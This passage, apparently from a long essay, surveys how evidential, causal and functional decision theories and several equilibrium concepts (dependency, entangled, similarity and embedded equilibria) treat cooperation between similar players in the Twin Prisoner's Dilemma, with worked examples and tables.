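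Leslie also limits what a person can quasi-cause. If two people behave alike because they have similar genes, each can quasi-cause the other's behaviour, but neither can quasi-cause the other to have those genes. A smoker whose habit indicates a gene for some disease does not ensure, by smoking, that her identical twin has the gene. The evidential formula has no such limit, because it treats a choice as evidence about a twin's genes as well as her choices.

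### When self-knowledge removes the evidence

That difference matters in the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. The problem imagines that smoking is harmless, but a lesion both makes people like smoking and gives them cancer. Since smokers are more likely to have the lesion, the formula seems to recommend giving up smoking because doing so is evidence of not having the lesion, even though giving up cannot remove it.

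Evidential theorists have a well-known defence, but it also threatens their case for cooperation. Suppose the lesion influences the choice only by producing a craving, or "tickle". Anyone who notices the craving already has evidence of the lesion, and whether she then smokes gives her no further evidence, so the craving "screens off" the act. Ellery Eells extended the defence to people who feel no particular craving. As *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains, he held that a common cause can affect an agent's acts only through her beliefs and desires. Her knowledge of those, the "metatickle", can therefore screen off the act too. An evidential reasoner with such self-knowledge smokes, and by similar reasoning she takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem and would defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

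Suppose two players grew up in the same town, and that growing up makes people trusting in half of all towns and wary in the other half. Trusting people cooperate 95% of the time and wary people 5% of the time, each independently of the other. The two players then make the same move about 90% of the time (0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905). A player who does not yet know her own temperament should treat her move as strong evidence of her partner's. Once she knows her temperament, her move gives her no further evidence about her partner's move.

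| What she knows | Chance the other cooperates if she cooperates | Chance the other cooperates if she defects | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Only that they share a town** | 0.905 | 0.095 | 2.72 | 1.38 |
| **That both are trusting** | 0.95 | 0.95 | 2.85 | 4.80 |
| **That both are wary** | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 1.20 |

She should cooperate if she has not yet noticed her temperament and defect if she has, whatever it is. Two trusting people still make the same move 90% of the time, but, as in Sobel's example, that does not make her move evidence of her partner's. The threshold formula does not apply either, because the chance of a match is 95% if she cooperates and only 5% if she defects.

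The example's figures describe people who usually follow their temperament. If all of them examined themselves and then did the calculation, trusting people would defect too, and everyone would get 1. So the records are a good guide only to partners who have not reasoned this way.

A player can also lose the evidence by learning how other people behave. Neal notes that if Alice knows what fraction of people like her cooperate, and each chooses independently, her own choice tells her nothing about her partner. If she does not know the fraction, her choice is one more observation of it. He models her initial knowledge as if she had already seen 2a people play, half of whom cooperated. If she then cooperates herself, the chance that her partner will do so is

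(a + 1) / (2a + 1)

and by symmetry this is also the chance of a match if she defects. In the million-dollar game, an evidential reasoner would go on cooperating until her knowledge was equivalent to having seen about 1,000 players. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, she would defect after the equivalent of only two. If she has seen one player cooperate and one defect, the chance of a match is 2/3, already below 5/7. Christiano likewise expects that having watched others play would screen off much of the correlation.

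Richard Jeffrey gave another argument for defection, based on a player's ability to anticipate her own decision. An act passes his test, called ratification, if it would still look best to a player who had already decided on it but might do something else. Suppose she has decided to cooperate and takes this as a sign that her partner has too. Defecting would then get her 5 instead of 3, so the decision to cooperate fails the test. If she has decided to defect and expects the same of her partner, switching to cooperation would get her 0 instead of 1, so the decision to defect passes.

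### Two ways to keep the correlation

Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, replies that similar players may share both an inclination and the process of deliberation that turns beliefs and desires into a choice. If so, a player who knows her initial beliefs and desires, or which way she is leaning halfway through, still does not know how the process will end until she decides. Until then, each possible decision is evidence of what her partner will decide.

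This reply is strongest for exact copies. Suppose a twin notices that she is leaning towards cooperation and thinks she is 80% likely to cooperate. She should then think the other twin is also 80% likely to cooperate. But the chance that their choices match is still 100%, because if she ends up defecting, the other does too. Jeffrey's test also no longer counts against cooperation, provided the copying extends to the step between decision and action. If a twin decided to cooperate and then defected, her copy would do the same, and she would get 1, not 5.

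The reply is weaker for players who are merely similar. Ahmed describes the shared process as chancy. If chance operates separately in each player, and a player knows the odds, her decision is again no evidence about her partner's. Each decision is like an independent draw from a population with a known rate of cooperation, as in Neal's example. So once two people who deliberate in the same style know that style well, they might be no more linked than two people with the same temperament.

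It is also uncertain how much self-knowledge a deliberating player can have. According to *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, Huttegger thinks that neither Eells nor Jeffrey adequately explained how an agent comes to fully know her own beliefs and desires. Huttegger argues that some realistic processes of deliberation break the correlation between acts and states, though he describes the proposal as modest. For exact copies, such a process would have to break the correlation between the twins' choices even though both twins go through the same process.

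A player can also keep the correlation by choosing a policy before she gets the information. The player from the invented town could decide, before she notices her temperament, to cooperate whatever she finds. At that point cooperating is worth 2.72 and defecting 1.38. Christiano thinks the effective correlation is likely to be much larger for people who choose in this "updateless" way, as if they had not yet learned the facts that screen it off. But the player must keep to the policy even if she turns out to be wary, when by her own later estimate cooperating is worth 0.15 and defecting 1.20.

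Choosing early helps only if the choice of policy is linked to what the other player does. The values of 2.72 and 1.38 are correct only if her temperament influences the policy as strongly as it would have influenced the move. If both players instead choose their policies by the same calculation, they are certain to match, so cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. But if she calculates while her partner follows his temperament, her policy is no evidence about him. He is equally likely to cooperate or defect, so a policy of cooperating is worth 1.5 and a policy of defecting 3.

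She must also decide how much of her knowledge to set aside. If she has watched thousands of people play, a policy that ignores only her temperament will not restore the correlation, because she can already predict her partner's choice from that record as well as she could by adding her own choice as evidence. But she cannot set aside everything, since she would then have no reason to think that her partner resembled her.

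## The logical view: cooperate because one computation settles both choices

An evidential reasoner cooperates with her twin because her choice is evidence of the twin's. Logical decision theories start instead from the computation that produces both choices. A player deciding what that computation should output compares a world where both copies cooperate with one where both defect.

### From timeless to functional decision theory

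The idea took shape in online discussions around 2009. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, added abstract computations to causal diagrams and had each player pick the output of her own computation that leads to the best result. He presented this as a formal version of Hofstadter's superrationality. Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, described the player as a program that takes all its memories and perceptions as input and returns the output with the best logical consequences. The theory came to be called updateless because the program does not begin by discarding the possibilities that its input rules out. Yudkowsky and Soares later proposed functional decision theory, which states the common idea in a form that is easy to compare with the causal and evidential theories.

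Dai illustrates the updateless part with a problem called counterfactual mugging. A program has $100, and a predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks for the $100. On tails, it pays the program $10,000, but only if it predicts that the program would have paid on heads. A program that updates on seeing heads will keep its money, since the $10,000 is no longer available. Dai's program still weighs both possible outcomes of the toss. If the predictor is accurate, a program that would pay on heads ends up with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one that would refuse ends up with $100. Dai's program therefore pays, even after seeing heads. A player who has noticed that she is wary would need the same disposition to stick to a policy of cooperating.

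### Choosing the output of a function

All three theories choose the act a with the highest expected payoff, but they calculate the expectation differently. If V is the payoff and x is what the player has observed, they maximise:

- **Evidential:** E[V | Act = a, x]
- **Causal:** E[V | do(Act = a), x]
- **Functional:** E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

The "do" comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation. It means setting one variable to a chosen value and recalculating everything that depends on it, without changing the rest. A causal reasoner sets her own physical act, while a functional reasoner sets the output of her decision function for the inputs P (her probabilities), G (her graph of what depends on what) and x (her observations). Anything else that depends on this output changes too.

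Her model therefore includes a variable for the result of the calculation she is doing. She can include this variable without knowing its value, so the model need not be circular. Yudkowsky and Soares cite a theorem by Stephen Kleene that shows how a program can contain an accurate description of itself.

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, draws the graph for exact twins. At the top is the output of the decision function that they share. One arrow runs from it to the player's move and another to her twin's move, and arrows from both moves lead to the payoffs. The player tries each output in turn:

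1. If the function outputs "cooperate", both twins cooperate and she gets 3.
2. If it outputs "defect", both twins defect and she gets 1.

She therefore cooperates. A causal reasoner could accept the same graph, but she would intervene on her own move instead of on the function. That cuts the arrow into her move and leaves her twin's move unchanged, so defecting is better by 1 + q, as before. If the other player's move doesn't depend on the functional reasoner's function, the graph has no arrow from the function to his move, and the functional calculation also favors defecting. So Topper's functional reasoner cooperates with her twin but defects against a causal reasoner.

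This calculation doesn't require a signal between the twins. When the player imagines changing her move, she also imagines a different output from the function behind both moves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare changing the move alone to imagining that a working calculator shows 3159 for 6288 + 1048 while the sum is still 7336. They use the comparison to answer the dominance argument. Defection dominates if the player holds her twin's move fixed, but if she lets it vary with the function, switching from cooperation to defection lowers her payoff by 2. In their view, every theory has its own notion of dominance, so dominance can't decide between theories. This weakens the case for defecting but doesn't yet give a reason to cooperate.

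They support this mainly by appealing to results. A causal reasoner gets 3 only if she commits herself to cooperating before she is copied. A functional reasoner gets 3 without a commitment, because after the copying she does what she would have committed herself to do.

A causal theorist can object that a player who reasons this way also imagines something impossible. If her function in fact outputs "cooperate", it could no more have output "defect" than the sum could have been 3159. Yudkowsky accepts this but replies that a player who is still deliberating doesn't know which output is impossible, while she already knows that two faithful copies cannot give different outputs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz notes that the theory also needs a way to work out what would follow from such an impossibility. Nobody has yet supplied a general one.

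The logical link can survive self-knowledge that would remove an ordinary correlation. In Yudkowsky's example, a predictor copies a man called Andy at seven in the morning, and Andy decides at eight. Andy's exact state at seven is the common cause of his decision and his copy's. An observer who knows that state but can't work out what it leads to still learns something about Andy's decision from seeing the copy's. An observer who had worked it out would learn nothing new, but a player who has finished the corresponding calculation about herself has already reached her decision.

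### How it differs from evidential reasoning

Evidential and functional reasoners can disagree even about exact twins. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a woman who must take either $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will strike her brain and make her do the opposite of what she decided. If that happens, she must pay $1,000 for a check-up. If she is convinced that she always decides on the $1, she will see taking the $100 as a sign that a ray has struck her. An evidential reasoner with this belief therefore takes the $1, which confirms the belief, while a functional reasoner takes the $100.

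Twins can have the same problem. Suppose each is almost certain that their reasoning will end in defection, and thinks she would cooperate only if a ray struck her. Cooperating would be evidence of a fault in her own brain. The ray would almost certainly have missed her twin, who would defect, so cooperating is worth about 0 and defecting about 1. If the twins were almost certain they would cooperate, defecting would be evidence of a fault. The other twin would still cooperate, so defecting would be worth about 5 and cooperating about 3. Evidential twins defect in both cases. They have a reason to cooperate only if they are much more confident that their reasoning will work properly than they are about how it will end. Functional twins compare 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting, whatever they expect to do, so they cooperate.

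Evidential reasoning also goes wrong in a case where nobody's brain misfires. Yudkowsky and Soares take it from earlier work by Soares and Benja Fallenstein. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest, perfect predictor finds out whether the rumour is true. It sends her a letter asking for $1,000 only if either the house has no termites and she will pay, or it has termites and she will refuse. She receives the letter.

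Once the letter arrives, paying is certain evidence that the house has no termites, and refusing is certain evidence that it does. The evidential reasoner would rather lose $1,000 than $1,000,000, so she pays. Knowing her own beliefs and desires perfectly would not change this, so the "tickle" defence doesn't help her. The functional reasoner asks what would change if her function gave a different output for this letter. The output affects whether she receives the letter, but not whether the house has termites. If the chance of termites is 10%, someone who would pay expects to lose $100,900 and someone who would refuse expects to lose $100,000, so the functional reasoner refuses.

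A causal reasoner also refuses, because paying cannot remove termites. With the twin case alongside, the three theories separate:

| | Exact twin | Termite letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal** | Defect | Refuse |
| **Evidential** | Cooperate | Pay |
| **Functional** | Cooperate | Refuse |

However, sharing a decision function with other people does not always matter. Yudkowsky imagines a gene that makes people prone to fatal throat abscesses and inclined to chew gum, although gum protects against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of chewers and 99% of non-chewers die, compared with 8% and 11% among people without it. He supposes that the gene gives its carriers a different way of deciding, so that they all run the same computation. A carrier who imagines avoiding gum should then imagine every other carrier avoiding it. That would not change who has the gene, so she should chew.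 Neal, who defends the causal theory, similarly thinks a functional reasoner should smoke in a case where a smoking lesion affects people's decision rules, since the decisions of others who share her function make no difference to her. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, by contrast, a player's payoff depends partly on the other player's decision.

### Partly similar players

Yudkowsky and Soares rely on a relation they call **subjunctive dependence**. Two systems that compute the same function both subjunctively depend on it, meaning that both would behave differently if its output were different. Causal dependence is a special case. If a scribe writes down whatever a calculator shows, her note depends causally, and therefore subjunctively, on the calculator's output.

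The systems need not work in the same way. Yudkowsky tells the story of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add up the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss saw at once that the answer was 5050, and adding the numbers one by one gives the same result. Small differences in what the players see need not matter either. If Andy's room has green walls and his copy's has blue ones, their thoughts will differ slightly, but wall colour gives neither a reason to choose differently. So an opponent might be linked to a player without being her physical replica.

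The right choice is harder to determine when the opponent is only somewhat similar to the player. Yudkowsky suggests drawing an arrow from the player's computation to an imperfect prediction of it and giving the arrow a probability, though he calls this reasoning "somewhat ad-hoc". Dai mentions logical relations weaker than equivalence, such as a program that gives the same output as the player's on only some inputs. Topper argues that similarity between two decision functions is relevant information that functional decision theory can use and causal decision theory cannot.

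Suppose that whichever move a player's function outputs, the other player's function outputs the same move with a probability of 80%. With Topper's payoffs, which are 10, 7, 4 and 1 in place of 5, 3, 1 and 0,

cooperating is worth 0.8 × 7 + 0.2 × 1 = 5.8

defecting is worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 10 = 5.2

so she cooperates. An evidential reasoner would do the same sum, but for her the 80% could come from any correlation. A functional reasoner can use it only if it describes how the other's move would vary with the output of her own function.

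Even then, "80% similar" is ambiguous. In this calculation, the other player makes the opposite choice from hers 20% of the time. If there is instead an 80% chance that he is an exact copy of her and a 20% chance that he is an unrelated stranger, cooperating is better by 1.8 rather than 0.6, however likely the stranger is to cooperate.

The 2024 paper *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* describes such links more precisely with a "dependence function", which takes a player's probabilities of choosing each move and returns another agent's probabilities. For an exact copy, the function returns whatever it receives. In the 80% example, a player who cooperates with probability x faces an opponent who cooperates with probability 0.2 + 0.6x. For someone who cooperates out of habit, the probability of cooperation is 1 whatever x is, so a functional reasoner would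 defect against him even if their past moves had always matched.

### Two copies with different numbers

In February 2010, Dai published a counterexample to his own theory. In it, a player learns that she has just been copied, that the copies are numbered 1 and 2, and that she is number 1. Each copy must choose option A or option B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose different options and nothing if they choose the same one.

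McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives a formal statement of the original theory. When the program receives an input X, it values each possible output Y at

EU(Y) = Σ M(X, Y, E) · U(E)

where the sum is over possible histories E, and U(E) is the utility of a history. M(X, Y, E) is the probability that E would occur if the program returned Y on input X. Dai calls M a "mathematical intuition" and leaves open how it works.

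Copy number 1 therefore has to estimate what her choosing A would imply about copy number 2. There are two natural answers, and both fail:

- **Number 2 would choose A as well.** By symmetry, if number 1 chose B, number 2 would choose B. Both options are then worth nothing.
- **Number 2 would choose B.** By symmetry, if number 1 chose B, number 2 would choose A. Both options are then worth $10, and number 1 must break the tie, perhaps by taking whichever comes first in the alphabet. Number 2 reasons in the same way and breaks the tie in the same way, so both choose A and get nothing.

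The program could still win if its mathematical intuition happened to be that number 1 would choose A and number 2 would choose B, whatever the other did. But whoever supplied that intuition would already have solved the problem.

Dai's repair, known as UDT1.1, is to choose a complete map from inputs to outputs. McAllister writes the value of a map f as

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E)

which does not mention the input that the program has actually received. Here there are four maps. Two give both numbers the same option and are worth nothing. The other two, "A for 1 and B for 2" and "B for 1 and A for 2", are worth $10 to each copy. The copies still have to break a tie, but because they break it in the same way, they now settle on the same map. Each then looks up her own number, and they choose different options. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of functional decision theory that chooses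 whole maps, although they use the simpler version in their paper.

Running the same program thus links the copies' choices, but it doesn't ensure the pattern of choices they want. Whether they get it depends on how the program treats differences in their inputs. The numbers, unlike the colour of Andy's walls, are useful because they let the copies act differently. Without some such difference, two deterministic copies would always choose the same option, whichever map they used. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar game, which punishes anyone who makes the same choice as a copy of a certain functional reasoner. That reasoner always loses, though other people might win. They consider the game unfair to her but admit that they have no general definition of fairness.

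In Dai's game the copies want the same thing, whereas in the Prisoner's Dilemma each wants a high payoff for herself. If the players in a Twin Prisoner's Dilemma have numbers, they can again choose between four maps:

| Map | Number 1 gets | Number 2 gets | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both cooperate** | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| **1 cooperates, 2 defects** | 0 | 5 | 2.5 |
| **1 defects, 2 cooperates** | 5 | 0 | 2.5 |
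| **Both defect** | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A player who values the maps as if she were equally likely to have either number will cooperate. If the temptation payoff were 7, the two unequal maps would average 3.5 and she would choose one of them, so one copy would have to accept 0 after seeing her number. If each copy instead looks at her number first and values the maps by her own payoff, number 1 prefers the map on which she defects and number 2 cooperates, while number 2 prefers the reverse. Each follows her preferred map, so both defect and get 1.

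## Equilibria for players who expect to act alike

The evidential and logical calculations each find the best move for one player, given her estimate of how closely the other player's move follows hers. But the other player is calculating too, and what they both do may not fit the estimate. Suppose each player thinks there is an 80% chance that the other will match her, whichever move she makes. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, both cooperate, so they match every time. If each puts the chance at 70%, both defect, and again match every time. The second pair would cooperate if they raised their estimate to 100%, but their record doesn't clearly justify that, because they can't learn from defecting together whether they would also have cooperated together.

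In an equilibrium for linked players, each player's move must therefore be best given her beliefs about the link, and those beliefs must fit what both players then do. Beliefs about moves that nobody makes are the difficult case. Nash equilibrium assumes that if one player had moved differently, the other's strategy would have stayed the same. The alternatives differ mainly in what they assume instead.

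### Dependency equilibria

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn proposed one alternative in 2003, and Spohn, Radzvilas and Rothfus, in *Dependency Equilibria*, work it out in detail. They begin with a joint distribution p, which gives a probability to each pair of moves. From it a player can read off how likely the other is to cooperate if she cooperates, and how likely if she defects. The distribution is a dependency equilibrium if every move a player sometimes makes has the highest expected payoff conditional on making it:

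Σₖ p(k | i) · u(i, k) ≥ Σₖ p(k | j) · u(j, k)

for every move i that she makes with positive probability and every alternative j, where k runs over the other player's moves. A correlated equilibrium would have p(k | i) on both sides, because it holds the other player's probabilities fixed when she considers switching.

For example, suppose both players cooperate with probability 5/14, both defect with probability 5/14, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 2/14. A player who cooperates meets a cooperator 5/7 of the time, and one who defects meets a cooperator 2/7 of the time. Both moves have an expected payoff of 15/7, or about 2.14, so neither player has a reason to change. The players' moves match with probability 5/7, the probability at which an evidential reasoner is indifferent between cooperating and defecting.

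The condition breaks down if a player never makes some move, because p(k | j) is then undefined. Spohn and his co-authors get round this by taking the distribution as the limit of a sequence. In every distribution in the sequence, each player makes each move at least occasionally, and the inequality has to hold in the limit. Both of the outcomes in which the players act alike pass this test:

- **Mutual cooperation.** Let both players cooperate with probability 1 − ε and both defect with probability ε. Cooperating is worth 3 and defecting 1. As ε shrinks to 0, the distribution approaches certain cooperation.
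- **Mutual defection.** Let each player cooperate with probability ε, independently of the other. Cooperating is worth 3ε and defecting 1 + 4ε. As ε shrinks to 0, the distribution approaches certain defection.

Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both qualify as equilibria because the definition requires only that some suitable sequence exists. In the sequence for cooperation, the rare defections happen together, so each player expects the other to defect if she does, which supports cooperating. In the sequence for defection, the rare acts of cooperation happen separately, so each player expects the other to defect even if she cooperates, which supports defecting. Players who always cooperate, or always defect, never observe anything that bears on these beliefs.

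The concept does rule out some outcomes. Spohn and colleagues prove that no player's expected payoff can fall below what she could guarantee herself, which is 1 in this game. One player therefore can't always cooperate while the other always defects. But an equilibrium can still be very unequal, as with these probabilities:

| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 0.2 | 0.4 |
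| **Player 1 defects** | 0 | 0.4 |

If player 1 cooperates, player 2 cooperates a third of the time, and if player 1 defects, player 2 always defects. Either move gives player 1 an expected payoff of 1, the same as mutual defection. If player 2 cooperates, player 1 always cooperates, and if player 2 defects, player 1 cooperates half the time. Either move gives player 2 an expected payoff of 3, the same as mutual cooperation.

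In a second theorem, Spohn and his co-authors prove that if a pair of moves is at least as good for everyone as some dependency equilibrium, it is a dependency equilibrium itself. This is another way to show that mutual cooperation is a dependency equilibrium, since both players prefer it to mutual defection, which is also one. They conclude that individual rationality need not conflict with the common good. However, the theorem doesn't establish that the players should choose mutual cooperation. They would need a further rule for that, such as always picking an equilibrium that no other outcome improves on for everyone, and the paper leaves the choice between equilibria open.

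The definition also accepts links that would be very hard to explain. In the Hi-Lo game, each of two players gets 2 if both choose the first option, 1 if both choose the second, and nothing if they choose differently. Suppose each is certain that the other will do the opposite of whatever she does. Each then expects 0 from either option, so neither expects to gain by switching, and a distribution in which they always choose differently is a dependency equilibrium.

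The paper explains the link, at least for the prisoners. They have committed crimes together for years, and each has shaped the other's beliefs and desires. Those beliefs and desires are a common cause of both choices, which is the authors' reply to the charge that their players believe in magic. But this explanation is open to the "tickle" argument if the prisoners know their own beliefs and desires.

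### Links that players believe in, estimate or reveal

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks which beliefs about a link would come true if both players held them. He calls any restriction on the players' possible joint decisions a "linking", and a linking is self-confirming if believing it leads both players to decisions that fit it. If both believe that they will decide alike, each compares 3 for cooperating with 1 for defecting and cooperates, so the belief is true. If both believe that they will decide oppositely, each compares 0 for cooperating with 5 for defecting and defects, so the belief is false. Armstrong's test would therefore rule out the strange equilibrium of the Hi-Lo game if the players broke their tie in the same way. But it doesn't single out cooperation. He notes that causal reasoners can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming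 linking, on which the other player will choose as if the two decisions were independent.

A comment on the online post *Conditions for superrationality-motivated cooperation* objects that players' decisions don't become linked just because the players believe they are. If both cooperate because of this belief, it doesn't follow that both would have defected had one come to think differently, so either might have been able to exploit the other. The objection is fair. The players cooperated because they believed their moves would match even if one of them chose differently, but their cooperation shows only that the moves did match.

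Scott Garrabrant's *Entangled equilibria and the twin prisoners' dilemma* considers small changes in the probability of cooperating instead of complete switches. Each player estimates how far the other's probability would shift if her own shifted slightly. In an entangled equilibrium, no small shift would raise either player's payoff by her own estimate. Garrabrant uses payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, and first supposes that the other's shift is always two-thirds as large as hers. Raising her own probability by 0.03 then lowers her payoff by 0.03, but the other's increase of 0.02 raises it by 0.04, so in the only equilibrium both players cooperate with certainty.

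In a second example, the estimates depend on how far apart the two players' probabilities are, and one of the three equilibria is bad for player 1. She cooperates about 71% of the time with a partner who always defects, and expects about 0.29, although she could get 1 by always defecting. She doesn't cut back because she expects her partner to cut back as well. A partner who never cooperates has no room to do that, but the definition doesn't check whether the imagined shift is possible. (Garrabrant calls his argument that an entangled equilibrium always exists an unverified sketch.)

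Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass link the players differently, by making them "translucent". As Spohn and colleagues describe the idea, each player's way of deciding is partly visible to the other. A player might therefore expect the other to notice a change of plan. Suppose both intend to cooperate, and one thinks that if she switched to defection, the other would notice with probability a and defect too. Her expected payoff from switching is 5 − 4a, so she keeps to cooperation if a is at least 1/2. Visibility helps less when both players intend to defect. A selfish partner who saw her preparing to cooperate would have no reason to follow, though a partner who resembled her might cooperate too.

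### When the other player may follow a change of plan

Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, reduce the link to a single number. They designed their "similarity equilibrium" to describe how language models use information about how similar they are to another player. Both players follow the same strategy s, which may be a probability of cooperating. If one of them considers switching to another strategy s′, she expects the other to switch too with probability b and to stay with s otherwise. The pair is in equilibrium if

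u(s, s) ≥ u(s′, bs′ + (1 − b)s)

for every s′. When b is 0, this is the condition for a Nash equilibrium. When b is 1, the players must be using whichever shared strategy gives them the most.

Suppose the payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each player now cooperates with probability x. If one of them switched to cooperating with probability y, the other would cooperate with probability z = (1 − b)x + by.

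1. Her expected payoff is 3yz + 5(1 − y)z + (1 − y)(1 − z), which simplifies to 1 − y + 4z − yz.
2. Substituting for z gives 1 + 4(1 − b)x + [4b − 1 − (1 − b)x]y − by².
3. As a function of y, this is a curve that bends downwards (or a straight line if b is 0), so if no small change from x helps her, no large one does either.
4. The slope of the curve at y = x is 4b − 1 − (1 + b)x.

Mutual defection, with x = 0, is an equilibrium if the slope there is not positive, which means that b is at most 1/4. Mutual cooperation, with x = 1, is an equilibrium if the slope there is not negative, which means that b is at least 2/3. For values of b in between, the slope is zero when

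x = (4b − 1) / (1 + b)

and each player cooperates with that probability.

| Chance b that the other follows | Chance that each cooperates | Expected payoff for each |
|---|---|---|
| **1/4 or less** | 0 | 1 |
| **0.4** | 0.43 | 2.10 |
| **0.5** | 0.67 | 2.56 |
| **0.6** | 0.875 | 2.86 |
| **2/3 or more** | 1 | 3 |

There is only one equilibrium for each value of b, so unlike a dependency equilibrium, this concept gives the players definite advice.

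The figures would be different if players had to switch completely or not at all. A player in a pair of defectors who switched to cooperation would expect 3b instead of 1, so mutual defection would hold up to b = 1/3. A player in a pair of cooperators who switched to defection would expect 5 − 4b instead of 3, so mutual cooperation would hold from b = 1/2. But a player can gain from a partial switch even when a complete one would leave her worse off. Suppose b is 0.6 and both players cooperate. If one player switches to defecting every time, she expects only 2.6. If she defects 10% of the time, the other defects 6% of the time, and she expects about 3.014, slightly more than the 3 she gets now. She gains because even a partner who follows her randomizes separately, so the two seldom defect at the same time.

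Full cooperation takes a stronger link between the players in a similarity equilibrium than in the evidential calculation, even though the similarity threshold of 2/3 is a smaller number than the evidential reasoner's 5/7. The two thresholds measure different things. In the evidential calculation, a partner who fails to match does the opposite, so a cooperator risks getting 0. In a similarity equilibrium, a partner who fails to follow a change sticks to the existing plan, so a player who goes on cooperating gets 3 for certain. This makes b comparable to Christiano's C, the difference that one player's choice makes to the other's chance of cooperating. A match rate of 5/7 for both moves corresponds to a C of 5/7 − 2/7, or 3/7, which is below 2/3. It falls between 1/3 and 1/2, which are the limits for complete switches and also the limits in the case of Alice and Bob. The similarity threshold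 is higher because the players have to resist partial switches as well.

Kundu and colleagues use payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Cooperating then lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the other does, so the curve becomes a straight line and the middle range disappears. Both players defect when b is below 1/2 and cooperate when it is above. If cooperation helps the other player more, the threshold falls, for example to 1/5 with payoffs of 6, 5, 1 and 0. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, cooperating lowers a player's payoff more against a cooperator than against a defector. Cooperation therefore becomes less attractive as it becomes more common, and in the middle range of b the players cooperate at an intermediate rate. Larger games may have no similarity equilibrium, and the paper gives one with three moves that has none for any b strictly between 0 and 1.

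The number b has to come from outside the game. At b = 0.5, each player cooperates two-thirds of the time, and since they randomize independently, their moves match 5/9 of the time. Two strangers who cooperated at the same rate would match just as often. The linked pair differs from the strangers in how they would change their strategies, and in equilibrium neither player changes. Kundu and colleagues don't claim that an ideally rational player would reason like this.

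### Players who include themselves in their predictions

Most models of learning treat an agent as outside the world it predicts. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, study agents that also predict their own actions. Such an agent assigns probabilities to possible "universes", each describing the agent and everyone else together. Within a universe, no player's move affects another's move in the same round. But the agent doesn't know which universe it is in, and its own move is evidence about that. If many of the more likely universes contain two similar players, the agent's choice to cooperate raises the probability it assigns to the other player cooperating.

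The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium for these agents. In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**, each player's policy is best given her own beliefs, including what she would infer from each move she might make. Those beliefs must correctly predict what the players actually do. Beliefs about moves that never occur are defined by a limit, as in Spohn's definition, and can differ between players. In an **embedded equilibrium**, the players share a "dependency distribution", which describes how their policies might be related. This relation could come from genetic kinship, or from a designer who makes a program play against itself. Each player uses the shared distribution to work out what the others would be doing if she made a move that she never makes.

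If the dependency distribution allows exact twins to make only matching moves, mutual cooperation is an embedded equilibrium. Mutual defection isn't, because a defector who considers cooperating expects her twin to cooperate too, which would give her 3 instead of 1. If the distribution treats the moves as independent, mutual defection is the embedded equilibrium and mutual cooperation isn't. The shared distribution thus determines which outcome is an equilibrium, which dependency equilibrium leaves open, but the players must already share a description of how their moves are linked. Without one, both outcomes can be subjective equilibria, since each twin may believe that the other would defect regardless of what she does.

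### Identical learners who never cooperate

Meulemans and colleagues also consider two identical players who have to learn that they are identical. The two play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Each cares only about the current round, so future rewards give neither a reason to cooperate, and earlier rounds matter only as evidence.

Each learner starts with two hypotheses. With probability α, the other player is her copy and follows the same policy, where a policy specifies a move after every possible history. With probability 1 − α, the other player's policy is an independent draw from the same pool of policies. The two learners have the same beliefs, make the same calculations and both break ties by defecting, so they make the same move in every round.

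Let m be the probability that a policy drawn from the pool would have produced the moves that one player has made so far. It starts at 1 and can only fall as the history gets longer. If the players are copies, a single draw has to account for both players' moves, which has probability m. If they are independent, two separate draws have to produce the same moves, which has probability m². After any run of matching moves, a learner's credence that the other is her copy is therefore

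αm / (αm + (1 − α)m²) = α / (α + (1 − α)m).

With these payoffs, cooperating always costs her 1, and the other player's cooperation is always worth 2 to her. She therefore cooperates when her credence in a copy is above 1/2, which is the same as

α > m / (1 + m).

At the start m is 1, so the learners cooperate immediately only if α is above 1/2. Otherwise they defect, and as mutual defection continues, m falls towards a limit, m∞, the prior probability that a policy from the pool would defect for ever against a defector. If α is greater than m∞/(1 + m∞), the learners eventually cooperate and continue to do so from then on. Otherwise they defect for ever.

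As an invented example, suppose half of the policies in the pool never stop defecting against a defector. Of the rest, half would first cooperate in the first round, half of the remainder in the second, and so on. Then m∞ is 0.5, and the learners will cooperate at some point if α is above 1/3.

| Rounds of mutual defection | m | Credence in a copy if α is 0.4 | Credence in a copy if α is 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
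| **0** | 1 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| **1** | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.36 |
| **2** | 0.625 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| **Limit** | 0.5 | – | 0.46 |

Learners whose initial credence that they are playing a copy is 0.4 defect in the first two rounds and cooperate from then on. Those who start at 0.3 become steadily more confident, but their credence never exceeds 0.46, so they defect forever, even though they are identical and have made the same choice in every round.

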